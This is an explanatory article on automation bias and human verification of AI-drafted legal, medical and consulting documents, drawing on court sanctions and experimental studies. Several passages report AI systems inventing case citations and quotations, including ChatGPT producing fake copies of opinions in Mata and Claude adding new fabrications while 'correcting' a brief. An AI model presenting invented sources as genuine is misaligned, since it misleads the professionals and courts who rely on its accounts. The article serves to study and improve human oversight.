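# Automation bias and the checking of AI-written professional documents

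## What is automation bias, and what does checking an AI draft involve?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit computers. It now matters to anyone who signs an AI-written document.

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model, an AI system that generates text, for a memorandum on whether a client may change its employees' shifts without notice. Within a minute or two, the lawyer has a nine-page draft that reads like the work of a competent colleague. It contains twenty claims, each with a citation to a court decision, a statute or a published figure. The lawyer, who has to sign it that afternoon, reads it through in a quarter of an hour and finds a clumsy sentence and a misspelt name. The lawyer still doesn't know whether the twenty claims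 are true, having looked only at the draft and not at the sources it cites.

Doctors, consultants, translators and officials who sign AI-written text are in much the same position. Courts dealt with AI errors in more than 1,400 cases over three years, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, and similar errors caught out journalists, academic researchers and government consultants.

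### Bias, complacency and justified trust

Accepting a machine's output without checking it is often sensible. Almost everyone, for example, rightly accepts a calculator's long division without redoing it. Trust is justified when the amount of checking fits how often the system makes errors and how much harm an error would do.

Overreliance means using an AI output that is wrong, or checking it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A lawyer can distrust the model and still file its draft unchecked because the court is about to close. Either part of the definition can also apply without the other. Someone who checks every citation carefully but misses an error has used a wrong output, while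 someone who checks nothing and happens to receive a correct draft has still checked too little. It is more natural to blame the second person, even though only the first used a draft containing an error.

Complacency is narrower than automation bias. It means checking an automated system too seldom because the system has usually been right, so it can arise only when the system has a track record. A lawyer who doesn't check the citations in the first AI draft they have ever received is not complacent in this sense, although they may well be showing automation bias.

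Researchers do not always draw these distinctions in the same way. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, which they consider close to complacency, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the strong form, people have seen the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could have consulted, so the concept excludes operators whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to do so. A pilot can check a faulty message against the gauges at a glance, but finding the court decision that contradicts a memorandum takes some minutes of work in a database. A signed memorandum with a false citation is therefore more likely to be a case of the weak form. If an employer allows no time for looking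 anything up, the error is probably not automation bias.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting output that is better than their own, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This wastes time when they redo good work.

### Two meanings of "omission"

Automation researchers divide people's mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong output, and an omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Writers on AI text also use "omission" to mean a gap in the text. From here on, "commission error" and "omission error" refer only to what the person does. False content in the draft is called an "inserted error", and needed content that the draft lacks is called "missing content".

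Inserted errors usually lead to commission errors, and missing content usually leads to omission errors. For example, a lawyer makes a commission error by filing a memorandum that cites an invented case, and an omission error by failing to catch that the memorandum leaves out a filing deadline. If the memorandum wrongly states that no deadline applies and the lawyer does nothing, that is a commission error, because the lawyer followed a false statement.

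Clegg, Vieane and Sebok made a similar distinction for decision aids between incorrect advice, which they link to automation bias, and missing advice, which they link to complacency. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a dangerous form of missing advice in medicine, in which a model given a narrow task leaves out a safety-critical finding it would otherwise have reported. Based on earlier research on automation bias, the paper predicts that the clinician will not find it independently. This is plausible because nothing in the model's output prompts the clinician to look.

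### From the control room to the cockpit

The concern behind automation bias is older than the term. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the work left to human operators after engineers automate an industrial plant. The control system is installed because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must then make sure that it is doing the job properly. Laboratory work on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

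An operator who only watches also loses the practice needed to take over, and takes over only when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human. More checking did not always help. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

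*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies the argument to office work. People who used to produce text now evaluate it, and evaluation is more passive, so they have a poorer grasp of the situation they are judging. A lawyer who had researched the memorandum would remember which authorities were thin and which looked promising but turned out to be irrelevant. The reviewer of a finished draft has no such memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats verification as a separate competence from knowing what the work is supposed to achieve. Bainbridge's operator had no way to check a fast computer's decisions as it made them, but the reviewer is better off in this respect because the memorandum does not change while it is being checked.

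Researchers first named and measured automation bias in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier, Linda Skitka and others later defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the cue instead of looking carefully for information. In a later simulation, pilots saw a false engine-fire message. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine, yet afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not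 enough to diagnose a fire.

### The 1999 experiment

None of this showed that the computer was making people less watchful, because pilots might have missed the same things without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared how people performed with and without the computer, and published the results in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes the comparison in detail.

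Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, and each flight lasted a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a marker, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events, and if a student missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

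Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel of messages that announced events and recommended a response. Its messages were correct for 88 events. It gave no message for six others, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

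Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without a message, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of the six wrong instructions. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. The gain came entirely from the 88 events that the aid handled properly, where the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. Subtracting those scores from the totals gives the results for the twelve events on which the aid failed: students with the aid averaged 5.64 correct responses, against 11.83 for those without it. A manager who saw only the totals would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but would not learn that its users did less than half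 as well as unaided people when it was wrong.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. This fits badly with the idea that automation bias is simply too high an opinion of the machine, and so do the questionnaire results from the Los Angeles flights. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility did make more errors of both kinds. Having the aid did not make the session feel easier or improve their steering.

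How far this applies to documents is less certain. The students took part for course credit and had to respond within ten seconds while steering. Divided attention may explain some of what they missed, though Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms. The lawyer has more time than the students did, but the students could find out the truth just by looking.

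### What can be wrong in a draft

The best-known fault in AI drafts is the invented source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the research service Lexis plans to label four kinds of error: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding (the point of law a case decided) attributed to a real case. In the last two, the source exists, but the draft misquotes or misdescribes it. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, similarly separates fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented material, and records all three in a single 2023 filing in *Mata v. Avianca*.

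Wrong figures are harder to spot than invented cases, and the error can come from the source itself. The discussion section of Skitka's report gives the students with the aid an accuracy of 65% on the six events without a message, but the report's own average of 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%. A drafter who accurately quotes the 65% would therefore repeat the report's error.

A rule can also be out of date. The source is real and the quotation exact, but a legislature has since repealed the provision or a higher court has overturned the decision. Charlotin has a category for this, and lists a Colorado case in which one side's filings cited four fabricated cases and a repealed law, and misrepresented four other cases.

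Finally, a draft can omit something it should contain, such as the exception that defeats the client's argument, the allergy that should be in the discharge letter, or the contrary study. Omissions differ from everything above because the reviewer has no sentence to check.

### Verifying one citation

Verification means comparing a claim in a draft with a source independent of the draft. Suppose the lawyer's memorandum says an appeal court held in 2018 that an employer must give thirty days' notice before changing shifts. Verifying this claim takes four steps.

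1. Does the source exist? The lawyer looks up the citation in a legal database and confirms that the name, court and year all match. A near match is not enough. The most notorious invention in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and there is a real and unrelated *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. A working link is not enough either, since UNC Law Library notes that databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that has the same citation.
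2. Does it say this? The lawyer opens the decision, finds the passage, and checks the wording and the number.
3. Does it support the point? The thirty days may appear in the losing side's argument or in a dissent, or may apply only to workplaces with a union agreement. Here the lawyer has to read around the passage and needs some legal knowledge to judge it.
4. Is it current? The lawyer looks for later decisions and amendments.

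The source used to check an AI draft has to actually be independent of the AI, not just appear to be. When the court challenged the lawyers in *Mata*, they produced copies of the missing opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, as Charlotin records.

Rereading a draft involves none of the four steps. The reader only compares the draft with itself and with whatever they happen to remember. This can catch some errors, since a reader may notice that page two contradicts page six, or know from experience that thirty days is wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so an invented case reads just like a real one. A lawyer who rereads the memorandum three times still has not verified a single citation, and is doing something similar to Bainbridge's operators when they filled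 in their logs.

The full procedure requires eighty small checks for twenty claims, and even those will not reveal missing content. To find omissions, the reviewer has to look beyond the draft, for instance by listing what such a memorandum should cover before reading it, or by running a new search on the question.

### Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

We can compare ways of working using two probabilities. The error rate, p, is the probability that a draft contains an error that matters. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a reviewer finds such an error when there is one. An escaped error is one still in the document when someone files, sends or publishes it, and the rate of escaped errors is p(1 − d).

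Suppose p is 10% and d is 60%. Out of 100 drafts, ten contain an error that matters. The reviewer catches six, and the other four go out. If the reviewer only rereads, and d is 10% as a result, nine go out.

Here p describes a whole document, so it can be high even when individual claims are very reliable. If a draft makes twenty claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, about 18% of such drafts contain at least one error. For drafts of the same length, a p of 10% corresponds to roughly one wrong claim in 190. Real errors probably cluster, as they did in the *Mata* filings, so these figures are only a guide.

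Three more quantities are measured in minutes. Search time, κ, is the mean time it takes to find an error that is present. Repair time, R, is the time needed to fix an error found before release, and downstream loss, L, is the time lost if the error is released. For the lawyer, R might be ten minutes spent finding a better authority, and L might be several days spent explaining the original one to a judge.

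A better AI system, with a lower p, may not reduce the number of errors that escape review, because the reviewer's d can change when p does. If p fell from 10% to 5% and d fell from 60% to 20%, four bad documents in 100 would still go out. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. So d could plausibly fall, but how much it would fall in document review has to be measured.

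## What happens when unchecked AI text is filed or published?

Courts provide the fullest public record of how errors escape review, because a judge who suspects an invented citation can question the lawyer under oath about its source. Sometimes nobody had checked anything. In one case, a clerk found the errors, but the lawyer still filed a brief with new ones.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a solo lawyer in New York, asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. In her February 2026 opinion, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla reconstructed what had happened.

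Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the two standard legal databases, at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time to go.

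Feldman also suggested that the automated check had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this incoherent. She accepted only that AI had invented the cases, so the only evidence for the three rounds of review is Feldman's own account. She wrote that even if that account were entirely true, he would have broken the rule that lawyers must read the cases they rely on.

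Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of its errors. MacMull also wanted the suit dismissed, so he was not trying to beat an opponent. Feldman asked him to check the corrected draft, but MacMull refused and told the court.

Feldman then submitted two more false citations. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he replied with a florid letter that attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a quotation from a law firm's article about the case. In August he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. The case he meant to cite was in several earlier filings, including one of his own.

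Automation bias explains only part of this. Failla found that Feldman either knew the citations were false or consciously avoided finding out, so he was not simply trusting the machine too much.

Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, or about 75 hours at the $575 an hour that Failla found reasonable. She reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman had limited means. The downstream loss, L, therefore fell partly on people who had not helped write the draft.

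### The Louisiana order

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case, the plaintiff's lawyer had the chatbot Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer then showed Claude the errors, let it correct them and filed the second version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. wrote in his order of 18 May 2026 that Claude "just made up more stuff", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that Edwards found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer and ordered him to take a course about using AI.

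The clerk's check worked, but it covered only the first draft. A model can introduce new errors when it rewrites a passage, and nobody had compared the rewritten version with any source. After the clerk's discovery, a lawyer who had assumed that one draft in ten contained a serious error had good reason to expect far worse from this model on this brief, and so to check the second version more carefully than the first. The lawyer has since promised that a person with a law degree will check every citation and quotation just before filing. That is the right time to check, provided that nobody changes the text afterwards.

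### Several signatures

More reviewers should catch more errors if each checks the document independently. If four lawyers each independently found 60% of errors, only about 2.6% would get past all of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). This calculation doesn't hold if each lawyer assumes that another has done the checking.

A brief filed for the defendants in a suit against the city of New Orleans cited nine nonexistent cases. In *Gentry v. Thompson*, Judge Carl Barbier (2026) recorded that he had ordered all four of the defendants' lawyers to explain why he should not sanction them. He had discovered the false citations himself, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*, and he found that two of the lawyers had used AI to create them. Both resigned. With nine false citations in the brief, a lawyer who looked up a handful of the cases would very probably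 have found one.

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an October 2025 case from the same federal district in which a lawyer admitted that he had not checked the citations in the final draft of a motion. He had left the drafting and review to a clerk and another lawyer. He did not know that the text had been through ChatGPT or a similar program, so he could hardly have adjusted his checking to that program's error rate.

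*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when the people who sign a document don't verify it, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to do it. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge sanctioned four lawyers on both sides of one contract case for failing to verify the authorities in their filings (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case*, 2026).

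### Rulings and consultants' reports

Judges can also pass errors on. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court vacated a trial judge's order in favor of a party who seems to have relied on invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, wrote that it was apparently the first known ruling of its kind. The trial judge should have been an independent check on the lawyer's citations. Without an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

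A month later two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings containing errors. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, they explained that an intern of Neals's had used ChatGPT and a clerk of Wingate's had used the AI search service Perplexity. Both drafts had skipped the judges' usual review before going onto the public record.

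Government reports have no opposing lawyer to check their citations. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee under a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises Australian welfare claimants. The report cited academic works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that he became suspicious when he saw a colleague credited with a book that he had never heard of and that sounded wrong for her. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model. Rudge spotted the problem just by reading, but only because he knew the supposed author's work. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look the book up. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) reported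 similar faults in another large consultancy's work.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin's database, the main public record of such court cases, has grown quickly. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

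Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves, while 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

The quarterly figures now seem to be falling. Charlotin told Robert that he had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He credits the decline largely to better AI models. But the drop of 59 between the second and third quarters could disappear as he finds more cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases in the database from earlier years, over 200 more than it held when 2025 ended. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, as they appear to, Charlotin finds many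 decisions months late.

Better models may still be part of the explanation. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, summarising a report in Nature, describes tests in which new models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. But the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. The share of false case citations fell from about 25% with the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with an early GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lower error rate per citation need not mean fewer false citations per document.

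Ibrahim and colleagues studied overreliance on AI in a broader set of incidents, beyond those in the courts. They used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, by title and description. They counted an entry as overreliance only if all three models labelled it that way. They found 147 such incidents, or 11% of the entries, between 2015 and 2025. The number rose as AI spread, and overreliance remained a sustained share of all incidents.

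The models' labels are rough. One of the researchers coded 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The reported results imply that this person agreed with 26 of the models' 37 overreliance labels and found 11 more cases among the other 63 incidents. At those rates, the whole database would contain about 310 cases, twice the published number. This estimate is itself uncertain because, according to the paper, the sample contained 50 labelled incidents and 50 others, not the 37 and 63 that its results imply.

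### Why a count is not an error rate

A filing enters Charlotin's database only if it contains an error, the error escapes review, someone then notices it, and a judge writes about it. Let N be the number of AI-drafted filings, and q the probability that an escaped error ends up in a written decision. The number of new entries is then roughly

N × p(1 − d) × q.

Only the middle part, the rate of escaped errors, describes how well people check AI drafts. If N doubles and p halves, the count stays the same. The count can also rise without anyone becoming more careless.

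N has almost certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that filings in US federal courts by people representing themselves, excluding prisoners, were 62% higher in fiscal 2025 than in 2019, although nobody knows how much of that is due to AI. Meanwhile q may be rising as judges grow more alert and as awards like MacMull's give other lawyers a reason to look.

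The value of q also depends on the kind of error. An opponent can expose an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to discover that the brief misdescribes it. Suppose filings contain 100 invented cases and 100 misdescribed ones, and that q is 50% for the first kind and 5% for the second. The database would show 50 invented cases and 5 misdescribed ones. An analysis reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* found that 53% of 3,609 documented errors were invented citations, 26% were misrepresented cases and 20% were false quotations. Inventions probably make up a smaller share of all errors than of documented ones, and missing content would hardly appear in the database. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).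 If that trend continues, the number of documented errors could fall while the number of escaped errors rises.

People who keep these records draw different conclusions from them. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, wrote that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but was proved wrong. The 2,334 cases and Lee's 100 are not enough to establish whether the problem is common.

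### What a rate per document would require

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared the documented American cases of AI hallucination with about 40 million court cases filed since January 2023 and calculated a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this counts only the errors someone caught. The denominator is also too large, because it includes every case in which nobody used AI.

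Researchers can measure the problem better in scientific papers, because they can check published references whether or not anyone has complained. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used software to compare 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers with publication databases, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, which suggests that the true rate of detectable cases was nearer 20 per 10,000. Just 27 papers contained over a third of all the suspect references.

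*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), a still larger audit, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimated at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone and found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Both audits measure errors against a known total of papers, but that total includes papers written without AI. They also check only whether each cited source exists, which is the first of the four steps in verifying a citation. Estimating an error rate for AI-drafted legal filings would require a random sample of filings, including those that nobody has challenged, and reliable information about which ones AI drafted. Auditors would then have to take every claim through all four steps and search separately for missing content. For 1,000 filings with twenty claims each, that means 80,000 checks, plus the search for missing content.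 Even then, if the auditors found serious errors in ten filings, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Auditors miss errors too. One way to estimate how many is to have two people audit the same filings separately. If one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, two more than they found between them. This assumes the two auditors' misses are unrelated. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher.

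Even a perfect audit of finished documents would measure only the rate of errors that escape review, p(1 − d), and not the draft error rate p or the detection rate d separately. An escaped-error rate of 4% could come from drafts that are wrong 10% of the time and reviewers who catch 60% of the errors, or from drafts that are wrong 4% of the time and reviewers who catch nothing. To tell these apart, researchers need the unreviewed drafts or an experiment with text whose errors they already know.

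## How often do professionals miss errors in experiments?

Researchers can measure the detection rate, d, by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers remove. In an experiment that closely resembled signing AI-written text at work, doctors removed about one in three planted errors.

### Twenty doctors and eighteen messages

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a study of 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor answered 18 messages from fictitious patients, starting from AI-drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained a serious error. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave only generic advice about stomach viruses,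 although it was about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which (22%) contained a serious error. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed 66.6% of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. About 15% of all the replies went out with a serious error, or between two and three per doctor.

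Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. At least 65% missed an error, so at least 20%, or four doctors in 20, edited the draft but still sent the error. A hospital therefore couldn't treat edits as proof that a doctor had checked the draft.

The type of error seems to have made little difference. Two drafts had inserted errors, one in the medicine's name and one in the vaccination advice, while the other two mainly had missing content, because they didn't tell the patient to get urgent care. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis case. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since 15 misses on that message and at least 13 on each of the others would put the average miss rate at 67.5% or more, above the published average. But the figures can be nearly right only if about 13 doctors missed each of the other three errors. That is two fewer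 than missed the ketoacidosis case, a difference that could easily be chance.

Most of these errors weren't hard to check either. A doctor might have to look up the current vaccination guidance, but the signs of ketoacidosis were in the message the doctor was answering.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because every doctor saw the same proportion of faulty drafts.

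### Wrong diagnoses

Automation bias is easier to demonstrate when researchers give some people good advice and others bad advice on the same case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

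Doctors with the error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. The two groups' average scores on a broader measure of reasoning quality were 84.9% and 73.3%.

These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the cases with bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the whole gap of 14.4 points came from the other three, and the group given bad advice got about 62% of those right. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. If the bad advice didn't affect doctors who never looked at it, and they were otherwise just as good at diagnosis, the doctors who did look got only about half of the cases with bad advice right.

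The trial doesn't show how much of this gap was harm from incorrect advice, because its comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Some of those doctors would have got a case wrong without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure performance without AI. Correct recommendations greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect ones lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

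Doctors may also stick with the AI after seeing evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments in which an AI's classifications implied a nonexistent difference between two groups. The treatment worked moderately and equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. The physicians trusted the AI's classifications despite having the information they needed to override it, which looks like the strong form of automation bias. In the second experiment, they didn't even realise that the treatment was useless.

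### The consultants' wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks in 2023. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would need human guidance. It was a brand strategy case whose right answer depended on combining spreadsheet figures with clues in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those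 with GPT-4 and the training materials.

AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct, a relative fall of about 23%. The paper's abstract describes this as "19% less likely".

The unaided group makes this result much easier to interpret than the patient-message result. About 35% of the consultants with AI got the problem wrong, but so did 15.5% of those without it, so a little under half of the AI users' wrong answers would probably have happened anyway. Without the unaided group, all of those wrong answers would have looked like failures to catch the AI's mistake.

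Graders also scored the recommendations for coherence. The average was 5.86 without AI, 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the training materials, so the group that was most often wrong wrote the most coherent answers. These averages include the correct answers, and the incorrect ones may have been less coherent. But a partner at the firm who judged the work by its coherence would have had little reason to suspect errors.

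The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Today's models are also far more capable. On the other task, developing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and got higher marks for quality. Like the students in the 1999 flight simulation, people with the aid did better than those without it when it worked and worse when it failed.

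Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier: an AI may succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI fail at easy tasks makes people less willing to use it than seeing it fail at hard ones. In theSstudy, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that would pay them $0.50 if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing more failures did lower the bids. The participants weren't professionals and weren't checking anyone's work, so the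 study measures willingness to use a tool, not ability to catch its errors. Still, it gives no reason to expect that a lawyer who sees a model miscount the parties to a contract will read its legal analysis with much more suspicion.

### Does expertise help?

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

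Experience therefore helped a great deal, but only when the suggestion was wrong, and the most experienced group still got most of those cases wrong. Across all 40 mammograms, that group would have scored about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion. The least experienced group scored about 62%, so they would have done better by copying.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score for comparison. The 12 cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, but that is unlikely to explain a 60-point drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats such simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirming, because the results could have other explanations.

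In an older experiment, however, verbal skill helped proofreaders much less when they used checking software. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues asked 33 undergraduates to proofread a one-page business letter. About half used Microsoft Word with its red and green underlining, and the others relied on their own judgement. Without the software, students with high verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors and the others made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17, so the stronger students' lead shrank from 7.3 errors to one.

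Galletta's team published a fuller version in 2005, with 65 students, that separated the errors Word flagged from those it didn't. The software helped with errors it correctly flagged, particularly for the weaker students. But the stronger students made omission errors, leaving about twice as many unflagged errors in the letter when the software was on. Both groups also made commission errors, spoiling correct sentences because Word had underlined them.

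The groups were small, so the exact averages don't mean much, but the comparison is still useful because the letter was the same with and without the software. Strong students working alone found many more of the errors, so the strong students using Word presumably knew enough to find them too but had stopped looking. A reviewer needs both the knowledge to recognise errors and the habit of searching for them, and the software seems to have weakened only the habit. Radiologists have to examine the mammogram whatever the suggestion is, which may be why the experts kept more of their advantage in Dratsch's experiment.

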